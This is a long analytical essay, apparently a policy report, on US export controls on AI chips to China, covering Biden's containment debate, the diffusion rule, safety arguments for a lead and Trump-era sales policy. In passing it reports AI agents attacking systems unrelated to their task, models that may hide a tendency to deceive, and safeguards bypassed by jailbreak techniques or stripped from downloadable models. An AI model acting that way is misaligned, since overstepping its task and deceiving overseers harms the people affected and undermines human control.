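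In May the G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted the same approach in its *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). The leaders wrote that their policies were "not designed to harm China" or to thwart its economic progress. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reads this as an answer to a frequent complaint from Beijing. Sullivan was still arguing for the approach in October 2024. Medill on the Hill reported him saying that it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War pattern, when rivals barely traded with each other.

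### How Chinese leaders and scholars saw it

Xi Jinping rejected the word "de-risking" in a phone call with President Biden on April 2, 2024. According to the Chinese government's account, which Pekingnology's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Joe Biden on the Phone* reproduces alongside the American one, Xi said that US measures against China's trade and technology were "creating risks". He said China was open to cooperation but would not "sit back and watch" if the US insisted on containing its high-tech development.

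According to the Chinese account, Biden also said that the US did not want to curtail China's development. The White House account omits this and says only that the US would protect its technology "without unduly limiting trade and investment". That is a weaker assurance, because trade can continue even while a country's development is held back.

Chinese scholars often use "containment" more broadly than American officials do. He, Li and colleagues (*Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies*, 2024) accept that countries normally control technology for national security. They object to controls that preserve "technological hegemony", and write that export control has become America's most important instrument for containing China's development. They take this claim from earlier research and don't test it. They describe leading countries as withholding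 critical technology to delay competitors, selling them mature technology, and putting the earnings into research. This is close to the sliding scale that the US followed before 2022. By their definition, that looser policy was probably containment too, and Sullivan's assurances that the controls covered only a narrow slice of technology would not have met their objection.

In May 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department issued guidance declaring that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export rules, then softened this to a warning about the risks. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, concluded in an essay translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that Washington wanted to reduce demand for Huawei's chips as well as cut off the company's supplies. The guidance is good evidence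 of an effort to weaken a Chinese competitor, since keeping American chips from China's army doesn't require telling other countries which Chinese chips to avoid. But it came from a different administration, so it proves little about what Biden's officials wanted in 2023.

### Western analysts who agreed, at least about chips

Gregory Allen supported the policy, but he described the chip rule in much harsher terms than officials did in October 2022. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, he wrote that the US was now strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". It was cutting off AI chips, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the parts for building those machines.

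Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, opposed containment. Geopolitical Economy, a site strongly critical of US foreign policy, quotes him as writing in Foreign Policy that Washington had openly embraced a "quasi-containment strategy". By 2026 some academics used "containment" as a plain description, including Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

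### What officials wanted in private

The best evidence on officials' private aims comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed former Biden officials. By summer 2021 the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) had set out their approach in an internal paper, which a committee of the government's top security officials approved. The staff believed that AI capabilities grew exponentially with computing power, so small early restrictions would have large effects later. They thought the need to slow China's technological progress outweighed the diplomatic damage.

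The interviews also help explain why these officials stopped aiming for a two-generation lead. They expected that China would soon be able to link enough older chips to match the computing power of advanced ones, which would make selling it older chips unsafe.

All this is hard to reconcile with Yellen's denial, but she had disagreed with the NSC staff in the internal argument. Her department doubted that the US could slow China for long and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, partly for leverage in later negotiations. Biden sided with the NSC staff. Yellen's speech may therefore be a better description of the policy she wanted than of the one Biden chose. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025) reports that a core group of officials argued about how to constrain China, not whether to.

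Former officials may remember their aims as clearer than they were. The Pentagon feared that China's forces were catching up, and someone with that fear could want to slow Chinese AI and still be content for the rest of China's economy to grow. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the officials sought "competitive coexistence" rather than dominance. It calls their alliance-building in Asia "soft containment", but that judgment is more about military and diplomatic ties than chips.

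### Testing the two labels

The evidence on civilian chips favors the critics. The 2022 rule covered sales to any data center in China, including those run by American companies. It did not cover powerful chips for single machines such as game consoles, but in October 2023 BIS restricted some high-end gaming chips too.

A narrower policy had already failed, which gave officials a reason other than containment to leave out a civilian exemption. In 2015 the US blocked Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to Allen, the university kept building leading supercomputers with banned Intel chips, which it got through shell companies. The lack of an exemption therefore doesn't prove that officials wanted to hurt civilian companies.

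The chipmaking controls are harder to explain as de-risking. SMIC had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometers, eight years after Intel. BIS restricted equipment for the factory making these chips, including older equipment, and Allen concluded that the US was trying to shut down the production line and push China below its existing level. The attempt failed, and SMIC went on to make 7-nanometer chips, though Allen said in his December 2025 testimony, published by CSIS as *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that it had by then been stuck at that level for years. The attempt is still evidence of the aim. The military argument can justify it only if any advanced Chinese chip factory is a threat, and on that view reducing risk differs little from holding the industry back.

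The effects on the wider economy support the officials' claim that they aimed to reduce risk, not contain China. The narrow scope of the measures is better evidence for this than Sullivan's example of record trade in 2022, since the chip rule came out only in October of that year. Allen noted that the performance limits affected a relatively small part of the chip market. He contrasted them with the measures against Russia, which the US had intended to cause a recession and inflation. Biden's August 2023 order limiting American investment covered only semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

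Cui writes that until June 2025 Washington insisted that export controls were a security matter and not negotiable. This rules out the idea that Biden's officials meant the controls mainly as a bargaining chip, but it can't show whether they aimed to reduce risk or to contain China.

### Containment in one sector?

The evidence fits a mixed policy in which the US tried to hold back China's advanced chips and AI but pursued de-risking in most other trade. Allen took a similar view in 2022 when he called the rule "not a policy of decoupling (yet)" and stressed its limited set of targets.

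NSC officials thought AI would reshape economics, politics and warfare, and that the first countries to master it would gain far more than the rest. If they were right, holding China back in AI would eventually hold back its whole economy, and the export controls would amount to containment even though they affected little trade at first. If AI turns out to matter less, the controls will do less harm to China's growth, but the case for them will also be weaker. This made it hard for officials to justify the controls by AI's importance while assuring Beijing that its growth was safe.

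Defenders could still reply that the controls limited China's computing power but did not stop its companies from using AI in factories, hospitals or offices. This is a fair answer for ordinary uses, many of which need far less computing power than training a leading model. It is less convincing if the largest economic gains come from the most advanced models.

### Why allies cared about the word

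Allied governments had more to lose than Washington from a policy of containment. In *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, Vaughan and Feng (2022) compared the situation with that of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. Alarmed by the Soviet blockade of Berlin, CoCom's members at first accepted controls on hundreds of goods. China was far more important to allied economies than the Soviet Union had been, and many allies saw it as less of a direct threat. In 2023 China bought 9 percent of the EU's goods exports and supplied more than 20 percent of its imports.

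De-risking let these governments restrict a few technologies without telling their exporters that the Chinese market was closing. The term was also vague enough for countries with different worries to sign the same statement. Chatham House's *G7 China statement could enhance global economic stability* (2023) called the agreement on economic relations with China the most important outcome of the Hiroshima summit.

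The term "de-risking" probably did more to keep allies together than to win them over. Sullivan said in his April 2023 speech that key allies had already followed the American chip controls, and von der Leyen had used the term only four weeks earlier. The term also did not settle how far allies would go with the controls. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the American approach remained hard to sell to them because fast technological change kept requiring new restrictions.

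### Bargaining or self-reliance

Beijing's best response depended on whether the US aimed to reduce risk or contain China. If the US wanted only to keep chips out of weapons programs, China could offer concessions such as inspections of chip buyers. But China had little to offer if the US wanted to slow its development, and building its own chips then made more sense.

He and colleagues argue that leading countries loosen their controls once the restricted country can make the technology itself, which is a reason to choose self-reliance in either case. They therefore recommend stronger research and more independent innovation. A Chinese official who believed this argument would invest in domestic chips even after accepting everything in Yellen's speech.

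American reassurance may also have come too late. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the controls while on Biden's NSC staff, was asked about China's will to make its own technology in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and replied that "the shot was fired" when the first Trump administration acted against ZTE and Huawei. Chhabra had an interest in saying so, since it makes his own policy less responsible for China's response, but Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency in chips is much older than the 2022 rule.

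China kept both options open for some time. At talks in London in June 2025, it agreed to approve qualified export license applications, and the US agreed to remove a series of restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had responded to Beijing's concerns about export controls in negotiations, though he does not list the 2022 chip limits among the measures it removed. The talks followed a dispute over China's rare earth exports, which suggests that pressure worked better than two years of arguing about the word "containment". In Cui's account, Beijing still seemed to hope that Washington would ease the chip controls. That hope faded between July and August, and the government put more emphasis on protecting its own chip companies from American competition.

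## October 2023 to January 2025: leadership in AI becomes an aim in itself

In its last fifteen months, the Biden administration came to treat leadership in AI as a security interest in itself. Officials still worried about Chinese missiles and surveillance, but also about who would have the most capable AI models, regardless of how those models were used. By January 2025, this concern had led BIS to announce a license requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to any country.

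### From weapons to models

When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the chip rule in October 2023, it still considered advanced AI models dangerous only because they could improve weapons and surveillance.

A year later, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made AI leadership a higher priority. Its first objective is that the US "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The administration warned that rivals might soon spend more on AI research than American companies could match. It wrote that losing the lead would harm American security and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms worldwide. Officials who accepted this argument could explain why the lead mattered without naming a weapon.

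Most of the steps Biden ordered to keep the lead were domestic. He told agencies to help AI specialists get visas, to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, and to protect AI companies from foreign spies. He also had the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute offer voluntary tests of new models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This leadership included developing safety tests and standards that other countries might adopt.

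The government's stated aims probably changed more than its private ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment's interviews with former officials, staff at the National Security Council had wanted to slow Chinese AI since 2021. By January 2025, BIS was describing even its October 2022 controls as an effort to stop foreign militaries from developing "advanced AI capabilities" as well as weapons models.

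### The diffusion rule and the world's compute

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before Biden left office. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the purpose was to keep the largest training clusters in countries with a low risk of theft or misuse, while letting others buy chips under conditions. The aim therefore concerned how compute was spread around the world, and China was only part of it. BIS sorted countries into three groups:

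- **The US and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the UK:** Companies could generally buy the best chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain rules. For example, they could not rent companies from outside the group enough compute to train one of the most advanced models.
- **Most other countries:** Small orders needed only a notice to BIS. Larger ones counted against a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, but data center operators that met strict security conditions could get much more.
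- **China and other countries under US arms embargoes:** The existing restrictions stayed in place.

BIS had previously worried about even small numbers of chips, because a military could use them. Now it also worried about the quantity needed to train a model at the "frontier", which it defined as the largest and most advanced models available at any given time. Countries in the middle group could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". This resembled the sliding scale the US had used for China before 2022, since the permitted models would improve as the frontier advanced, but the chip allocations were fixed for three years.

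BIS gave safety as one of its reasons for the rule. It feared that advanced models would help untrained people in any country make chemical or biological weapons. It wrote that if the largest clusters and most advanced models spread in stages, there would be time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. The rule would have controlled this spread only in part, because BIS exempted models that anyone can download and let people everywhere keep using the best American models over the internet. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month most companies were due to start complying, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

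### How a lead could buy time for safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more ambitious version of the safety argument, in which the leading country uses its advantage to slow its own AI development. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, competes with Chinese AI companies and therefore has a commercial interest in the controls.

In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that smugglers could hide trade on that scale, but could hardly hide $10 billion or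 $100 billion of it. If the US enforced its controls well, he concluded, only the US and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

That essay was about power. Amodei thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. He added a safety argument for a lead soon afterwards, in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk. If the US were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

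If the two countries were level, Amodei expected both to keep going as fast as they could. AI has great economic and military value, so neither would stop without very strong evidence of danger. Each would also have to worry that the other's systems were unsafe and that the other would use them to dominate. Opponents of American AI safety laws often argued that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down. Amodei agreed, and saw export controls as a way for the US to be careful without falling behind, but he added that the plan "may be futile".

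In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei argued that developers should learn to examine a model's inner workings before building truly powerful AI. Researchers might then find a tendency to deceive that the model's answers don't reveal. He thought a lead of one or two years could determine whether this method was ready in time.

His own dates suggest it might not be enough. He was confident that researchers could reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. If that takes at least five years, it will happen in 2030 or later. He also thought very powerful AI could arrive by 2027, and a two-year pause starting then would end in 2029. Anthropic did have a more optimistic goal of detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

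### From more chips to more time

The argument needs a lead measured in months or years, but export controls produce a lead in compute. A simple model shows how one might turn into the other. Suppose that the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of a each year, and that the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year. The follower can then match the leader's present model after T years:

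T = log(k) / log(a × g)

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. With a = 4 and k = 10, the ratio that Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated for April 2026, the lead is about 20 months if the follower's compute doesn't grow and about 13 months if it doubles every year. These estimates are rough, partly because Amodei's figure includes savings from better chips, which the controls are supposed to keep from China.

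Both results fall within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives as a goal. The company argues that the US could secure this lead by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). But it describes the American lead at the time as "at least several months". With a lead of that size, a country that spent six months on safety might have little or no lead left.

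It would also have to know how large its lead was, and a rival has good reason to hide its best models. Officials might take more time than they have if they overestimate the lead, or be afraid to take any if they underestimate it.

### Will the leader use the time?

Export controls may make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they don't require anyone to be careful. The companies also compete with each other, and each could use its advantage over China to move faster.

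Amodei replied in 2025 that American companies, unlike the US and China, are all subject to the same laws. If Congress required safety tests, no company would lose ground to a domestic competitor by doing them. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on laws that Congress may not pass. His view that a lead can compound also makes it harder to use a lead to slow down. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that pauses for six months may give up more than six months of progress.

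The record so far gives the objection some support. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He called on companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. He would have had less reason to call for limits if American companies had already been using their lead to be cautious.

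He also defended not slowing down earlier. He wrote that when people proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are far more useful to study, so an extra year to study them would help more now. On this view, the US was right to wait until AI became more powerful before using its lead to slow down. The argument is reasonable, but a company can use it to put off caution repeatedly, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

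Anthropic slowed down slightly in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six months in his original example, and the delay was one company's decision.

A lead can also help defenders without a general slowdown. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software. Anthropic says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers with an equally good model could have searched for the same bugs at the same time. This is probably the best example so far of a lead improving safety, although it gave defenders time to prepare for a danger and did not remove it.

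The danger may still arrive later from developers who take fewer precautions. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese developers have also released many models that anyone can download, and users can remove the safeguards from those. A 12-month lead would give defenders that long to prepare for such models, but it would not make the models safer.

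### Do the controls make the race worse?

Even if the leader intends to be careful, the follower may react by racing harder. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within days.

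Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If such an advantage could let one country dominate the other, as Amodei's account of AI suggests, Beijing would have good reason to take large risks to prevent it. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control AI that powerful.

Amodei answered in 2025 that the US and China would race by default, with or without export controls. He had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest in American attempts to discuss AI safety, and he thought only very convincing evidence of danger could change this. Anthropic goes further and argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US has a large lead.

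This may be right if Beijing wants something that only Washington can give. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the US to threaten to restrict trade in order to get a deal that limits both sides. A threat gives the US leverage only if it is willing to withdraw the threat in return for a concession. If American officials consider the lead essential and won't trade any of it away, they have much less to offer.

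In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries, much as the diffusion rule had favored close allies. He hoped the whole world would eventually join, but members would have to reject the use of AI for repression, a condition the Chinese government is unlikely to accept. The coalition might be a good way to organize allies, but it does little to address the worry about how Beijing would respond.

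It is also hard to blame the controls for the whole race, because the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and AI would be valuable to China even if the US sold it every chip it wanted. The controls probably make cooperation harder, but nobody knows how much there would have been without them.

### Catching up with fewer chips

DeepSeek's success prompted another objection to the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that they may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently. Chinese developers can also learn from methods that American researchers publish.

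In the formula, greater efficiency means a larger a. Suppose that scarcity led the follower to improve sixfold a year instead of fourfold. With a tenth of the leader's compute and no growth in its supply, it would catch up in about 15 months instead of 20. But if selling it chips cut the leader's compute advantage from tenfold to twofold, it would catch up in only six months, even if it improved only fourfold a year. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show that the controls can encourage efficiency and still lengthen the lead.

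Amodei also argues that efficient methods help everyone. When a new method halves the cost of a model, companies usually spend the savings on a better model, so those with more chips still end up with better models. Anthropic adds that finding such methods takes many experiments, which require compute. A developer short of chips can therefore try fewer ideas, which counts against the claim that scarcity speeds up research.

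But published methods matter more than this reply suggests. The 20-month estimate assumes that the follower becomes more efficient as quickly as the leader. If American companies kept their best methods secret and the follower improved only twofold a year, the lead would be more than three years. Secrecy could add more time than the chip controls do, though it might also slow the spread of safety research. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

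### Raimondo's doubts

Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for the controls as Biden's commerce secretary, voiced some of the strongest doubts about holding China back. In December 2023 she was asking for more money to enforce the chip rules, and *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) takes its headline from her words.

A year later, Raimondo told The Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a ‘Fool’s Errand’* (Ward and Fitch, 2024) reports that she still considered it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing, but thought export controls were little more than "speed bumps".

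Raimondo proposed to rely on American innovation instead. She told Ward and Fitch that the CHIPS and Science Act, which provides $53 billion for chip factories and research in the US, "matters more than export controls". Asia Times quotes her as saying that the US had to "run faster" and "out innovate" China. Her proposal resembled the domestic part of Biden's memorandum. The Treasury had already doubted in 2021 that the US could slow China for long. But her department had tightened the controls three weeks before the interview appeared, and issued the diffusion rule three weeks after.

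Whether "speed bumps" are a failure depends on the aim. They are no use to an official who wants to stop China from ever building advanced AI, but slowing China down is the whole purpose for someone who wants an extra year to make AI safe. The Journal reported Raimondo's stronger claim, that the controls had not held back China's progress. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the controls, told ChinaTalk that the right question was where China would be without them. He thought that if China had the chips as well as the talent and energy, it would be in a much tighter race with the US. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

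In later Senate testimony on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that the administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain and extend the American lead.

Raimondo's alternative also has a drawback for anyone who wants the lead for the sake of safety. Amodei told Schneider that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and he expected the US would have to do some of both. But the more it speeds up, he said, the less time it has to be careful. If the US invests in chips and AI and China advances as fast as before, the lead may grow, but powerful AI also arrives sooner.

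## 2025: market share for American technology

President Trump's officials still aimed to lead in AI, but during 2025 they began to measure that lead by how much of the world used American technology. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, described the race as a contest over chips, models and applications and said that "the metric is market share". Officials called these products, together with the related software and cloud services, the American technology stack. By Krishnan's measure, the US gains when it sells chips abroad, perhaps even to China, though someone who wants as large a lead as possible would count a sale to China as a loss.

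### From "dominance" to adoption

In an order dated January 23, 2025, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). He did not mention China, chips or exports, and officials could have taken "dominance" to mean either a technical lead or high sales. Howard Lutnick, who became commerce secretary in February, seemed to have a technical lead in mind. According to notes by investingLive, he promised in January to pursue restrictions that would keep the US ahead of China in AI, and he accused DeepSeek of misusing American technology.

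On May 13 the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. On the same day BIS issued its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, and another about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. The Huawei warning fits a contest for market share, but the warning about Chinese models is harder to reconcile with one, because a Chinese company that trains its model on Nvidia's chips is a customer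 for American technology.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected to the rule's aim as well as its paperwork. Biden's officials had wanted to manage how compute spread around the world, but Sacks said in June that diffusion "is how technology companies win", according to MeriTalk, and that officials had to balance security against market share. He was thinking mainly of countries other than China. Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* quotes him as saying that "restricting China makes sense" but that the US had to "win the rest of the world" while it had the market to itself.

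The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, 2025, called for exporting the full AI stack to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It described failing to meet foreign demand as "an unforced error" because those countries would turn to America's rivals. But it also described denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security. It proposed location checks to confirm that chips were not in countries of concern, and more monitoring where smuggling was likely. It also proposed new controls on the subsystems inside chipmaking machines, since the US and its allies restricted the main machines but not many of their components.

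Trump signed the *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) the same day to put the export half into practice. It let groups of companies propose packages containing chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The companies had to name the target countries, explain who would own and run the data centers, and obey US export controls. In return, the government would offer loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. One stated purpose was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

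A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes the plan as a turn from restricting American AI to promoting it overseas, which is true of its policy toward most countries but not China. Officials had proposed tighter controls on China than those Biden left in place, and the plan gives no reason to sell AI chips to Chinese companies.

### The H20 and the word "addicted"

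Eight days before the plan appeared, the administration said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the US limits for that country. According to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), officials stopped the sales in April, allowed them again in July, and then announced that the government would take 15 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia said it could have sold $8 billion of H20s in a single quarter, according to Newsio (2025), and Trump had met its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before the reversal.

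Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC on July 15. He said the US was selling China only its "fourth best" chip, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best". According to Quartz, he argued that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own", so the US should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and keep them buying. In a phrase that became notorious, he said China should get enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*, Bloomberg Law).

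This looks like the sliding scale from before 2022, but officials then measured down from the best American technology, whereas Lutnick measured up from the best Chinese technology. If C(t) is the performance of China's best chip in year t, and s is the size of the step, his rule for the best chip that China may buy is:

P(t) = C(t) + s

If Chinese chips improve quickly, the US has to sell better ones, even if they are nearly as good as its own best. If Chinese chips stop improving, the permitted level stays the same, even while American chips improve quickly. Officials applying the old rule had to know how advanced the leading companies were, but under Lutnick's they have to know what China can build, which Beijing has reason to hide.

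The H20 didn't clearly pass this test. Its total processing performance had to be below 4,800, while Huawei's 910C scores around 12,000. The H20 offered Chinese buyers fast memory, Nvidia's software and a large supply. The H200, which Trump agreed to sell in December 2025, fits Lutnick's rule better.

Lutnick also told CNBC's Brian Sullivan that the renewed sales were linked to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which China had been withholding. The magnets and the theory about developers may both have influenced the decision. But if Washington mainly needed the magnets, it may have used the theory to present a concession as a strategy.

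On the day of the interview, Sacks said in Pittsburgh that if American companies have "say, 80% market share" of AI in five years, "it means we won", and that if Huawei has it, "we did something very, very wrong" (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, 2025). According to CIO Dive, he also thought winning required more innovation than the competition, the most infrastructure and the biggest ecosystem.

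Sacks's test covered the whole world, so China's importance to it depends on how much of the world's AI hardware China buys. Suppose American companies have 95 percent of the chip market everywhere else and sell nothing in China. If China buys a tenth of the world's chips, American companies still have more than 85 percent of the world market. If it buys a quarter, they have 71 percent and miss the target. The case for selling to China therefore needs either a very large Chinese market or some benefit beyond the sales. Lutnick and Huang claimed several such benefits.

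### Do developers stay where the chips are?

In a CNBC interview that Sinocism reproduces, Huang said that China was home to half of the world's AI researchers and that "the platform that succeeds is the platform with the most developers", as with Windows and the iPhone.

Developers usually program Nvidia's AI chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which turns their programs into instructions for the chips and includes ready-made routines for common jobs such as multiplying matrices. When researchers in Beijing publish code that uses CUDA, a company in Brazil can run it most easily on Nvidia's chips. That company may then write more code for the same platform. If Chinese researchers moved to Huawei's software, the company in Brazil would have a reason to consider Huawei's chips too.

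This argument justifies sales to China only if developers' choice of software depends on which chips they can legally buy there. That is only partly true, because they can also rent Nvidia's chips abroad, keep using those they bought before the ban, or buy from smugglers. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling. Smuggling is evidence that Chinese customers prefer Nvidia, as Huang had argued, but also that a ban doesn't end their use of CUDA, so legal sales would strengthen an attachment that already existed.

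Lutnick's word "addicted" also implies that leaving is painful. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace the code written for Nvidia's, check that its models still give the same results, and retrain its engineers. It pays most of this cost once, but any savings on chips recur. In a hypothetical case, switching costs $50 million and cuts a company's chip spending by a tenth. A company that spends $20 million a year on chips would need 25 years to recover the cost, while one that spends $2 billion would need three months. A small company would have less code to move, but the companies that buy the most chips, which matter most to both governments, can most easily afford to leave.

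Chinese companies also have to consider whether the supply of American chips will last. Between April and August 2025, the US government banned sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and then put a charge on them. After that, a Chinese company might reasonably pay extra for a chip whose supply American officials could not cut off.

A speaker on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200 predicted that once Huawei's chips caught up, supposedly addicted companies would switch "in days or weeks". That is probably too fast for a company training a leading model across thousands of chips, and the change in the market in 2026 appears slower and more uneven. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips had passed half of China's market while Nvidia kept the most demanding work. One would expect this if software makes switching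 hardest for that work.

### Do sales take business from Huawei?

Krishnan argued that American exports deprive companies such as Huawei of revenue and so slow their technical progress. Losing demanding customers to American companies could also make Huawei learn more slowly, because such customers find faults in a chip and its software.

Krishnan's argument works only if Chinese companies that buy American chips buy fewer Chinese ones as a result. During a shortage, they may not. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, selling another Nvidia chip in China doesn't reduce Huawei's income and gives China more compute. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story, said in June 2026 that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply.

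凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) cites shipment figures from the research firm IDC that Reuters had seen. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44 percent) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, which made up for at most about half of Nvidia's decline. Other Chinese chipmakers filled part of the gap, since nine of the eleven that IDC tracks shipped more than the year before. Nvidia's 2025 figure may also include orders that customers rushed through before the April ban. Even so, Huawei could very likely have sold another 200,000 chips if it had been able to make them.

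Huawei's main constraint is manufacturing. It can't use TSMC, and US controls restrict the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory needed for its chips. The controls on tools and memory therefore limit Huawei's income far more directly than sales of Nvidia's chips do. Denying China the machines to make chips while selling it finished ones is a consistent policy, and the action plan contains part of it. The drawback is that Chinese AI companies get more computing power in the meantime.

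Defenders of sales can reply that a shortage doesn't last forever. Companies build factories for the customers they expect in three or four years, so Huawei might build fewer if it expected to compete with Nvidia. This reply would be strong if private investors alone decided how much China spends on chips. But the ChinaTalk speaker thought Xi Jinping would demand investment in Huawei whatever Washington sold, and that Beijing would limit imports to protect demand for domestic chips. If so, Huawei can count on having customers when it plans its factories.

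### Can Washington use the dependence?

The last claimed benefit is leverage, since Washington can threaten to withhold American chips if Chinese companies need them. Lutnick still held this view in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted tighter limits, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H20 described the difficulty of knowing how addicted to American technology China was willing to become, how addicted the US could make it, and whether the US could later use the addiction. The speaker thought that both sides of the debate wanted the US to come out ahead in AI but disagreed about how.

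A threat to stop selling chips is weaker than a threat to stop selling oil, because a data center full of H20s keeps working after a ban. The buyer loses future growth, which matters in a field where demand for compute doubles within a year, but it has time to find other suppliers. Washington can also carry out the threat only a few times, since customers learn from each ban to prepare for the next one.

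The magnet deal is the best evidence that the US had leverage. It had withheld the H20 since April and, according to Lutnick, got something in return for allowing sales again. But China was using leverage too, and the US had to give up a security restriction it had imposed only three months earlier. Because each side depended on the other, they made a trade, but this dependence did not give Washington control.

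Huang argued that China's military would not rely on chips Washington could cut off. Chinese banks and internet companies could reason the same way, so American leverage might fail. Huang's reassurance and Lutnick's plan can both succeed only if other Chinese buyers ignore the risk of dependence that the military recognizes.

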